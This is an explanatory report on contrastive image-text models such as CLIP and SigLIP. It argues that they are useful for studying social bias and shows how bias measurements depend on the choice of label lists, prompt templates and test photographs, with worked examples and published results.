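# Why contrastive vision-language models are a useful testbed for studying multimodal bias

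## How contrastive image-text models work, and the argument for studying bias in them

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the best-known example, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in 2021, and researchers at Google DeepMind followed with SigLIP in 2023. Given a photograph and the words "a photo of a nurse", either model outputs a score, but neither can write captions or generate images. With many such scores, people can label images, search photo collections, or let another AI system work with the content of a picture.

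The numbers can also shift with the apparent gender, race or age of the person in the photograph. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *CLIP the Bias*, for instance, that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. They also argued that contrastive models are a good place to study social bias in multimodal systems generally, which handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what these models compute.

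### Two encoders, one space

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a text into another list of the same length. The halves work independently: changing the text does nothing to the embedding of the image. But because the two lists have equal length, each can serve as an arrow in one shared space, and software can compare an image with a sentence by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

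$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A model with this design learns to put a picture of a dog near the word "dog" only by training on hundreds of millions of images from the web and the texts that came with them. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, encodes them, and computes the similarity between every image and every text, which gives N² similarities. Training raises the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lowers the rest, which match an image with another image's caption.

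Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced SigLIP, write CLIP's loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) as follows. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ the embedding of its text, both scaled to length one, so that $x_i\cdot y_j$ is a cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

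The left-hand fraction compares image $i$ with all N texts and gives the share of the total that goes to its own text. The right-hand fraction does the same for text $i$ and all N images. If the true pairs account for the whole total, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is zero. If all similarities are equal, each fraction is 1/N and the loss is log N. The model also learns the number $t$, which magnifies small differences in similarity. The inverse of $t$ is called the temperature.

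The loss is lower when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. This assumes that the other captions don't match the image, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy. For example, if a batch contains two photographs of golden retrievers, each captioned "my dog", each caption counts as a mismatch for the other photograph.

SigLIP keeps the two encoders and changes the loss. It treats every one of the N² combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this text belongs to this image:

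$$L_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The denominators no longer sum over the whole batch, so each pair's term doesn't depend on the other pairs' scores. The extra number $b$ compensates for mismatched pairs far outnumbering true ones. In a batch of 32,768, only one combination in 32,768 is a true pair. Zhai and colleagues start training with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, which gives two unrelated embeddings a match probability of about 0.000045, near the actual rate of 0.00003. They introduced the sigmoid loss for engineering reasons. It needs less memory than CLIP's loss and gave clearly better models at batch sizes below about 16,000, though the difference shrank with larger batches.

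The label "contrastive" has since become slightly imprecise, because training can now include other tasks. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept SigLIP's architecture but also trained the model to write captions through an attached decoder and to match its representation of a cropped or partly masked image to that of the full image. The release leaves out the decoder, so users still get an image encoder and a text encoder, which they use in the same way as before.

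### Labelling and searching

The most common use is zero-shot classification, labelling an image without any training on the labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, sets out the procedure. The user writes each candidate label as a text, often with a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds every label, the image encoder embeds the image, and software computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each label $k$. It then divides by the temperature $T$ and applies a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

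$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The instructions for OpenAI's *CLIP* software include an example that compares a diagram of CLIP with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The software multiplies cosine similarities by 100, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01. The other columns were calculated backwards from the probabilities that OpenAI prints.

| Label | Cosine similarity, relative to the top label | Times 100 | Exponential | Probability |
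|---|---|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99.28% |
| a dog | −0.0546 | −5.46 | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| a cat | −0.0580 | −5.80 | 0.0030 | 0.30% |

The seemingly near-certain answer rests on a similarity gap of about 0.055 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the multiplication by 100, the same similarities would give roughly 35%, 33% and 33%. The probabilities are also relative to the labels the user supplied, because the softmax makes them add up to 100%. If "a diagram" is removed from the list, the probability of "a dog" rises to 58% for the same picture.

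SigLIP could in principle avoid this, because its loss yields a separate yes-or-no probability for each image-text pair, so every label on a list could come out improbable. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that the SigLIP loss does not give probabilities normalised over classes. In practice, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains, zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax over the candidate labels anyway. The constant $b$ then cancels out, and the calculation has the same form as CLIP's.

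Cross-modal retrieval uses the same similarities for ranking. In text-to-image retrieval, the text encoder embeds a user's query, and the software sorts a collection of images by their similarity to the query. Image-to-text retrieval sorts texts by their similarity to an image, and zero-shot classification is a case of this with a very small collection of texts. Neither direction of retrieval needs a softmax, since only the order matters.

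In tests by Tschannen and colleagues, contrastive models were better at finding a caption for a photograph than a photograph for a caption. The tests used COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and counted how often the top result was correct. A base-sized CLIP model from OpenAI found the right photograph for a caption 33.1% of the time and a right caption for a photograph 52.4% of the time. The SigLIP 2 model of similar size reached 52.1% and 68.9%. Part of the difference between directions comes from the test, since COCO has several captions for each photograph and any of them counts as correct.

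### How generation differs

A generative model has no list to choose from. A chatbot that accepts pictures produces its answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image $v$ and the text so far; the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a complete answer $w_1,\dots,w_m$ is therefore a product,

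$$p(w_1,\dots,w_m\mid v)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}p(w_k\mid v,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}),$$

and an early word affects all the later ones.

Many image generators work by denoising, which Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains through two processes. The forward process gradually adds random noise to a training image until only noise remains. The network learns the reverse process. To make a new picture, the software starts from fresh noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

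A contrastive model with fixed weights gives a single similarity score for an image and a text, and the score is the same every time. A generative model usually gives different results when run twice on the same prompt, and someone then has to judge what the results show, such as whether the doctor in a picture is a woman.

### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has several technical meanings in machine learning that have nothing to do with discrimination, and *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a taxonomy of them. One is the bias term, such as the constant $b$ in SigLIP's loss described earlier. Another is inductive bias, the assumptions a learning system needs to generalise beyond its examples.

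A third kind of bias is closer to the subject of this report. In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) gave CLIP images for which several labels were correct, each answering a different question. One image showed a building, someone standing and the written word "note", and CLIP gave "stand" the highest score. Across a test set comparing objects with written words, CLIP's preferences split almost evenly, 50.28% to 49.72%, but on most individual images the preference was strong, and the researchers could not predict its direction. This is a real defect, but it concerns which question the model answers and need not involve any social group.

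*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) characterises social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups. Two other papers define it more narrowly. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) limits it to differences of a kind people usually consider unfair, and *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a paper on bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, follows an earlier survey in tracing the unequal treatment to historical and structural inequalities of power. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* also distinguishes representational harms, such as stereotyping, from allocational harms, in which a group gets fewer resources or opportunities.

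Social bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats social groups, when people have grounds to call that difference unfair. Researchers can measure the difference, but whether it is unfair is a judgement. Sensitive attributes such as gender, race or age define the groups. Annotators or software usually assign these attributes based on a person's appearance, so researchers write of *perceived* gender rather than gender.

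### The argument of 2024

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues made their case in a single paragraph. They were about to train more than 150 models to find out whether balancing the training data reduces bias, and they wanted to explain why all of these would be contrastive. Xiaohua Zhai, the first author of the SigLIP paper, was among them, so the argument comes partly from people who build such models. It has five premises, which in slightly expanded form are these:

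1. Contrastive models share many of the difficulties of multimodal systems. They have an open vocabulary, so that any text can serve as a label or query. They allow externalization, in that users can interact with them in ways that expose internal associations. Nobody can specify in advance the mix of images and texts they will meet in use. And no definition of bias for them is well established.
2. Contrastive models show strong social biases.
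3. They are easier to analyse than generative models, for example through zero-shot classification or cross-modal retrieval.
4. They are in wide and growing use, both in critical fields such as healthcare and as ingredients of other models. The examples are Florence, CoCa and OWL-ViT, three vision systems with contrastive training in them.
5. Their biases can appear downstream, for example in captioning and retrieval.

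The first premise rests on a contrast with ordinary supervised classifiers. A bank's model for loan applications has two possible outputs and a fairly well-known population of applicants, so one can check whether it approves men and women at equal rates. According to the paper, statistical definitions of fairness like this one do not extend easily to a system whose inputs or outputs are unbounded.

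The first premise, that contrastive models resemble other multimodal systems, is in tension with the third, that they differ from those systems in a helpful way. Both can be true only if whatever makes contrastive models easy to analyse leaves the hard parts of the problem in place. But a researcher who runs a zero-shot test has to write down a finite list of labels, so the test's vocabulary is no longer open.

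The fifth premise uses one word for two different situations, retrieval and captioning. Retrieval is a downstream task that uses the contrastive model itself. For example, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares bias in the embeddings with bias in the rankings those embeddings produce. Captioning also needs a model that generates text, and there may be much further training between the encoder and the caption.

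### Components and stand-ins

The five premises include two kinds of reason for studying contrastive models, and a person could accept one and reject the other. One is that other systems use these models as components, just as engineers test a tyre because cars run on tyres. The other is that researchers expect findings about these models to apply to other multimodal models, just as engineers test a scale model of a car in a wind tunnel because they expect air to flow around the real car in much the same way.

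Premises 4 and 5 treat the contrastive model as a component of larger systems. Supporting them requires evidence that particular systems contain such an encoder, that its bias survives later training, and that swapping it for a less biased one changes what the finished system does. It is easy to document that systems use these encoders. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, note that the text-to-image systems DALL-E and Stable Diffusion contain CLIP models. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 multimodal language models by combining 70 image encoders with three language models. They froze each encoder, first trained only a connecting layer that passes its output to the language model, and then trained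 that layer and the language model together.

Other systems often reuse only one half of a contrastive model. A picture-reading chatbot of this design doesn't need the text encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt and leaves out the image encoder. When researchers find a bias by comparing images with texts in CLIP, they are measuring both encoders together. A system that uses only one encoder may not have the same bias, so it has to be tested separately. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, which is to measure social bias in several pre-trained CLIP models and in new models trained on top of them for other tasks, then see whether the measurements agree.

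Premises 1 and 3 treat the contrastive model as a stand-in for other systems. This requires that findings about causes or remedies in contrastive models also hold in systems that work differently, even if no chatbot uses a CLIP-style encoder. The only way to find out is to run the same test on both. For example, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the perceived gender of people throughout a public dataset of some 400 million image-text pairs, and counts how often each gender appears in images whose texts mention particular social categories. A linear fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in both CLIP, which scores how well images and texts match, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. Stable Diffusion commonly uses CLIP's text encoder, so some of this agreement could come from the shared encoder rather than a shared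 way of learning from data. Comparing CLIP with a generator that has no CLIP component would be a cleaner test.

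## Open vocabulary and the choice of labels

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of labels. One trained on a thousand kinds of object has a thousand outputs in its final layer, and adding "stethoscope" means collecting labelled photographs of stethoscopes and training again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning*, use the term "close-set assumption" for the premise that a model can identify only categories that were in its training set. A contrastive model has no final layer with one output per label, so any text a user types can serve as a label. Researchers call this an open vocabulary.

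The range of text that CLIP accepts is finite but very large. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the text encoder reads up to 76 tokens, each from a list of about 49,000, which allows more than $10^{340}$ possible inputs. The paper also mentions two earlier large image models whose designers chose sets of 1,000 and 18,291 labels. An auditor could test every label in either set, but not every input that CLIP accepts.

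### Why the usual fairness criteria don't carry over

Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a classifier to give each outcome equally often to two groups $a$ and $b$. Writing $\hat y$ for the classifier's output,

$$P(\hat y=y\mid a)=P(\hat y=y\mid b)\quad\text{for every outcome } y.$$

Equalized odds, another common criterion, requires the same equality among people whose true outcome $z$ is the same:

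$$P(\hat y=y\mid a,z)=P(\hat y=y\mid b,z)\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } z.$$

For a bank's loan model, $y$ is "approve" or "refuse" and $z$ is whether the applicant would repay.

Both definitions must hold "for every" label, but an open vocabulary has no fixed set of labels. A model might treat men and women alike on a hundred occupations and differently on the next one. Equalized odds also needs a correct answer to compare with, and there is no correct answer to whether someone is suspicious based on a photograph of their face. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues add that statistical definitions of this kind can give contradictory results under different set-ups. In a contrastive model, changing the list of labels can be enough to cause this.

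### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a contrastive model a photograph of a ten-year-old and two labels, "doctor" and "thief". If the softmax weights, $e^{s_k/T}$, are 3 for "doctor" and 4 for "thief", the software labels the child a thief with a probability of 4/7, or 57%. The user then adds a third label, "child", which fits the picture well and has a weight of 13.

| Label | Weight | Probability with two labels | Probability with three labels |
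|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 3 | 43% | 15% |
| thief | 4 | 57% | 20% |
| child | 13 | not offered | 65% |

"Thief" falls from 57% to 20% and is no longer the top label. But the model hasn't changed, and neither have the embeddings of the photograph and of the words "doctor" and "thief". The ratio between those two labels is still 4 to 3, because the sum of the weights cancels out of it:

$$\frac{p_{\text{thief}}}{p_{\text{doctor}}}=e^{(s_{\text{thief}}-s_{\text{doctor}})/T}$$

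At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a ratio of 4 to 3 corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of about 0.003.

Adding a label can even reverse a comparison between groups. A second photograph, of an adult, might have weights of 5 for "doctor", 4 for "thief" and 1 for "child". With only "doctor" and "thief" as labels, "thief" gets 57% for the child and 44% for the adult, so the model looks biased against children. Adding "child" as a third label changes these figures to 20% and 40%, so the same model looks biased against adults.

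A claim like "this model labels children as thieves" is therefore incomplete without a list of the other labels the model could choose from. The measured harm depends on both the model and the label set. It can still be real, since somebody may well deploy the model with the two-label list.

### The FairFace experiments

OpenAI's researchers observed this effect in 2021, when they tested CLIP before releasing it. They used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by perceived race, gender and age. CLIP had to choose among 21 labels. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with "man" or "woman". The other seven were three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and *Evaluating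 CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper by an overlapping group, both report the results.

CLIP put 4.9% of all the photographs into a non-human category. It put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women into a crime-related one. The percentages by race were these:

| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
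| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the non-human column, Black faces are mislabelled almost twice as often as those of any other group, a familiar and ugly pattern. The crime column is more surprising, because its highest figure is for white faces. The other fourteen labels may explain this. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's similarity to "a photo of a person" with its similarity to a text that also named the person's race. For Black and Asian faces, the text naming the race tended to score higher. For white faces, the plain text scored higher in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases in three datasets, so a label such as "white man" often fits a white man's face loosely. If the correct labels fit one group's faces less well, "thief" needs less similarity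 to score highest. A simple check would be to replace the fourteen labels with the single word "person" and run the test again.

People under 20 fared worst, with about 18% given a crime-related label and 14% a non-human one. The researchers then added the label "child" and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of each age group given either kind of harmful label.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
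|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the label "child" nearly eliminated the harmful labels for small children, halved them for teenagers, and barely changed them for adults, as one would expect from the softmax arithmetic. A photograph of a six-year-old is still exactly as similar to "thief" in the model as it was before, so the harmful labels return if the next developer leaves "child" off the list. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of categories "class design" and count it among the main causes of biased output. With CLIP, the user makes this choice, and the software returns a result for any list of labels.

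### Other choices a tester makes

The wording around a label also affects accuracy. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how templates such as "a photo of a" change CLIP's accuracy on eleven image collections. Templates raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, but 4.93% of all images were labelled correctly with the bare class name and incorrectly with the template. Given the rise in the average, about 6.8% must have changed from wrong to right, so adding a template changed whether CLIP was right on more than a tenth of the images. On satellite photographs, it lowered accuracy from 46.38% to 42.38%.

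Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to how closely an image resembles the template with the label left blank. On the satellite photographs, the model was more accurate on groups of images closer to the blank template, with a correlation of 0.9. Light fine-tuning on a few labelled examples reduced the correlation to about 0.2. As a remedy, they train the model to score all images alike against "empty" prompts such as "a photo of nothing".

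None of these eleven collections tests for social bias, but the finding is a reason for caution in tests that do. A template that raised an image's similarity to every label by the same amount would not change the image's classification, because the softmax depends only on differences between the labels' scores. But it would affect a search, which compares different images with one text. If posed portraits are more similar to the phrase "a photo of a" than snapshots are, and one group appears more often in posed portraits, that group will rank higher for both "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a thief."

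The competing labels also affect the result, and even a seemingly neutral one such as "person" can introduce bias. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP applies "person" preferentially to white and male faces. If the choice were between "criminal" and "person", a white man would therefore be less likely to be labeled "criminal", even if his photograph were exactly as similar to that word as everyone else's.

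CLIP also makes more mistakes when a wrong label is close to the right one. OpenAI's researchers had it describe surveillance camera images by choosing among at least six captions, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one that mentioned a red car when the picture showed a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

Labels can also compete when they answer different questions. The FairFace list has this flaw, since a white man can also be a thief, but the softmax makes the two labels share one total probability. Menon and colleagues, whose work was discussed earlier, tried to specify the question by adding prefixes such as "This is a photo of text that reads" to the labels, with erratic results. When objects competed with actions, the prefixes helped CLIP choose the action but made it much worse at choosing the object. The researchers attribute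 this to CLIP's separate image and text encoders, since a prefix can change only the labels' embeddings.

A tester who looks beyond the top label must also set a probability threshold. OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP official photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as the possible labels, and kept every label above a minimum probability. With the minimum at 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so the lower threshold admits labels that score only slightly above that. A user who sees only the top label would not see the stereotypes in these lower scores.

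In another test, which used labels from three commercial image-recognition services, lowering the threshold changed which labels looked typical of men. At 4%, "executive" was typical of men. At 0.5%, CLIP also attached it to women, and "suit" and "tie" became the labels that distinguished men. A study that reported only one of these thresholds would have given a rather different account of the same model and photographs depending on which it chose.

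### Comparing an occupation with nothing

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose a set-up that gets rid of most of the competition. To measure how strongly CLIP associates an occupation with men or women, they offered it two labels, the name of the occupation and the empty string, which is a text with no characters in it. With $s_o$ for the image's similarity to the occupation and $s_\varnothing$ for its similarity to the empty string, the probability of the occupation is

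$$p_o=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_o-s_\varnothing)/T}}.$$

They averaged this separately over all images of perceived men and all images of perceived women, took the absolute difference, and averaged the differences over all occupations. The score for "nurse" no longer depends on whether "doctor" is on the list, which is an improvement when comparing 150 models, as they did.

The empty string isn't a neutral zero point, though, because the text encoder gives it an embedding like any other text, and photographs of men and women may not be equally close to that embedding. Suppose the men's photographs are closer by 0.003 and everything else is equal. At a temperature of 0.01, an occupation that gets 50% for women then gets about 43% for men, and the same shift lowers the men's percentage for every other occupation on the list. A tester could look for this by checking whether the gaps for unrelated occupations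 favor the same gender.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not regard SigLIP's scores as calibrated probabilities, so they had the model choose between images instead of between labels. They drew one photograph of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which showed, for example, a nurse. Because this test uses only one text, no second label can distort the result. However, every other difference between the two photographs can affect the choice, including how well each suits the wording of the query.

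### What users can draw out of a model

In 2024, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues linked open vocabulary to externalization, their term for the way multimodal systems disclose their internal reasoning by letting users interact with them. This can expose people to biases that nobody anticipated. As an example, they asked Imagen, Google's text-to-image system, for a picture of a manager talking to a secretary, specifying only the colour of their clothes. Imagen showed the managers as men and the secretaries as women.

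A dual encoder, meaning a model with separate image and text encoders, can't produce a label it wasn't given when it classifies. CLIP only scores the texts it receives, whereas Imagen had to draw a person and so had to supply a gender that the prompt had left out. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite a photograph of a female astronaut that a classifier could misread as a "housewife in an orange jumpsuit", but a CLIP-style classifier can return that phrase only if someone has included it among the candidate labels. Generative recognisers don't have this restriction. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Recognition with Large Language Model* (2023) describes one that names objects without being given a vocabulary, and a chatbot can likewise produce "housewife" without being given the word.

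In an image search, the user supplies a word and the model selects the people. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP models to search FairFace for photographs that matched charged words. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men, although the query named no group and the photographs showed only faces. With OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, "homemaker" returned women, and Indian women far more than other women. Nobody built these models to find terrorists or homemakers, and the associations came to light because someone typed the words. This seems to me a fair example of what "open vocabulary" means.

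A dual encoder has this property in part. It outputs a single score for each image-text pair, with no explanation and no way to ask a follow-up question, so "internal reasoning" overstates what it reveals. A chatbot can reveal far more in an ordinary conversation, but it can also refuse to answer or withhold an association. CLIP returns a score for any pair a user submits, even the label "nanny" with a congresswoman's portrait.

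### Does a finite list close the vocabulary again?

One objection to the premise is that nobody ever tests an open vocabulary, because CLIP becomes a classifier with 21 outputs as soon as a researcher writes down 21 labels. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue more generally that a finite list of queries brings back the closed-set assumption, now through the user's list instead of the training set. *Do Visual-Language Grid Maps Capture Latent Semantics?* (2024) likewise observes that many open-vocabulary methods are evaluated with a closed vocabulary.

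Miller and colleagues tested what happens when the correct label is missing from the list. They took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and removed the correct label for each one, so that every answer had to be wrong. They then checked whether the wrong answers could be identified by their low confidence, and mostly they could not. With a threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the answers CLIP got right on the full list, only 46% of all the answers above the threshold were right. For SigLIP the figure was 52%. Similarly, when the list has no suitable word for a face, the software may well report a confident answer.

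Entering a whole dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues extended the ImageNet list with related nouns, accuracy fell. They also tried adding 2,500 random strings such as "braxl", hoping they would catch the pictures without a correct label. CLIP matched about 15,000 of the 50,000 such pictures to these strings, and its accuracy on the ordinary task dropped from 62.1% to 57.3%. Long lists also make bias tests harder to interpret, because each label is chosen less often as the list grows. A test with ten thousand labels could find hardly anyone labelled a thief, which could wrongly reassure a developer who plans to use five.

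A contrastive model lets researchers try many lists of labels with little computation. The two encoders work separately, so 10,000 photographs and 3,710 labels need 13,710 encoder runs, after which the 37 million similarities are simple multiplications. Girrbach and colleagues assembled that many social categories from two earlier word lists, and kept about 2,600 that were common enough in the training data to analyse. Once a tester has stored the similarities, removing a label only requires repeating the softmax. The 21 labels of the FairFace test allow about two million different sublists, and an ordinary computer could work out the gap between two groups for every one of them. Researchers usually report a single number, but they could report how far the gap varies with the list and whether it ever changes direction.

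Girrbach and colleagues partly avoid this dependence on the label list. They measured gender bias in CLIP by average similarities, without a softmax, so adding "child" to the list does not change the score for "thief". Their conclusions still depended somewhat on the words. Bias in the training data predicted bias in the model less well for one of their two word lists. They think this is probably because that list contains more adjectives and other general terms, which often occur in captions with no people in them. Raw similarities are also further from what a user sees. When a classifier harms someone, the harm comes from the label it assigns, which depends on the other labels in the list.

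I find the reply convincing for single words. Testers do close the vocabulary, but they can see where they closed it and easily reopen it. They can't, however, measure sensitivity to words that never entered the pool. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, built their pool from word lists in earlier research and suggestions from GPT-3.5, of which they kept about 40%. They describe the resulting 374 words as incomplete and skewed towards Western concerns. Phrases are even harder to cover. Testing all ordered pairs from 3,710 words, nearly 14 million, would be laborious but possible, whereas a five-word phrase like "housewife in an orange jumpsuit" wouldn't appear in a list of this kind unless someone had already thought of it.

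## The missing inference distribution and the choice of test images

Photographs raise the same difficulty as words, because nearly every bias score is an average over images and somebody has to choose the images. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write this average out. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability a model gives to label $y$ for image $x$, and let $s$ be 1 if the person shown belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise. Their measure of association bias is the largest value, over all groups and labels, of

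$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[f_y(x)\mid s=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[f_y(x)\mid s=0]\,\right|.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of images, or how often each kind of image occurs. The formula can't be evaluated without $\mathcal D$. A bank can take its $\mathcal D$ from last year's loan applications, but CLIP has no single $\mathcal D$ because anyone can download it and use it on different images. One user may sort holiday photos while another searches a newspaper's archive. This is the "lack of data distribution at inference time" in the first premise of the 2024 argument, where inference means the stage at which people use a trained model.

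Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needed a substitute for $\mathcal D$ to compute any scores. They used FairFace, the similar UTKFace, and MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes, so each model received three association scores. To test whether a model leans towards "man" or "woman" when an image gives no evidence of either, they averaged over 8,000 photographs from ImageNet.

### How this differs from distribution shift

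Researchers have studied distribution shift, a related problem, for much longer. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes it in terms of source domains, which supply the training data, and a target domain, where the model must also be fair.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, including Alabdulmohsin, 2022) gives a medical example. The researchers trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a telemedicine service in two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on further cases from that service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The researchers looked for what had changed and found that the Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and, in at least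 one subgroup, sent more photographs per case. They also state that a demographic parity gap stays the same in a new place if the mix of inputs within each group is unchanged.

Measuring a change in bias requires a baseline. Schrouff and colleagues had an American figure for the age gap, so they could say that the gap grew in Colombia. CLIP has no such original figure, so nobody can say in the same sense that its bias grew when a newspaper started using it. The training data could supply one, but no user's own collection is likely to resemble that data.

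### Cooks in kitchens

Suppose a model gives the label "cook" a score of 0.6 for any photograph taken in a kitchen and 0.2 for any taken in an office, whoever is in it. If men and women appear equally often in both places, their average scores are equal. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men are in kitchens and the rest are in offices, the women average 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 and the men average 0.28, a gap of 0.24.

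The second example is a model that does treat women differently, scoring them 0.1 lower than men in both places. The table gives the women's average score minus the men's.

| Women in kitchens | Men in kitchens | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.14 |

On the last two sets of photographs, the model that ignores gender looks more biased than the one that penalizes women. In the middle row, the model that penalizes women even gets a perfect score, because the kitchens in the photographs cancel out the penalty.

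The first model's gap of 0.24 could be a bias in the model, the images or the use. Replacing a woman with a man in any of the photographs would not change the photograph's score, which is a good reason not to blame the model. If a researcher collected the photographs for a test and happened to find more women in kitchens, the gap is a flaw in the test. If the photographs are a company's own archive, a search for "cook" really will favour women. That may be harmless if the people in the kitchens are cooks. If many are office staff making tea, most of the people wrongly labelled as cooks will be women, even though the model makes the same mistake about men making tea.

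The 0.24 therefore depends on both the model and the images, and changing either can remove it. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) proposes training models to be fair at every value of background factors such as location, so that they stay fair when the mix changes. The first model already treats men and women alike in each location, so it stays fair if the images show everyone in the kitchen, but not if they show mostly women there.

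Unlike this model, real ones may also link the surroundings themselves with gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that CLIP could associate pilots with men even if its training data showed no such link, because cockpits look like machines and other images connect machines with men. In that case, a tester who treats the cockpit as a neutral background would miss part of the bias.

### What the test photographs contain

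Real test sets do have such patterns. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, sorted the captioned photographs of COCO into 20 topics and found that men were overrepresented in sports scenes and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. They blacked out every person and trained a classifier to guess the gender from what remained. It scored 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for a classifier given the whole photograph.

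The researchers also built a search method that cannot have a gender bias of its own. It ignores the pictures and compares captions by the words they share, after a program has replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with "person". They scored the results with MaxSkew, which measures how far the most over-represented group exceeds its expected share of the top results. For the top 25 results, this gender-blind method scored 0.29 and CLIP 0.28, while a random ordering scored 0.15. With equal numbers of men and women in the collection, the scores were 0.25, 0.24 and 0.14. CLIP may still respond to gender, since two methods can get similar scores for different reasons, but a score of this size is not evidence that it does.

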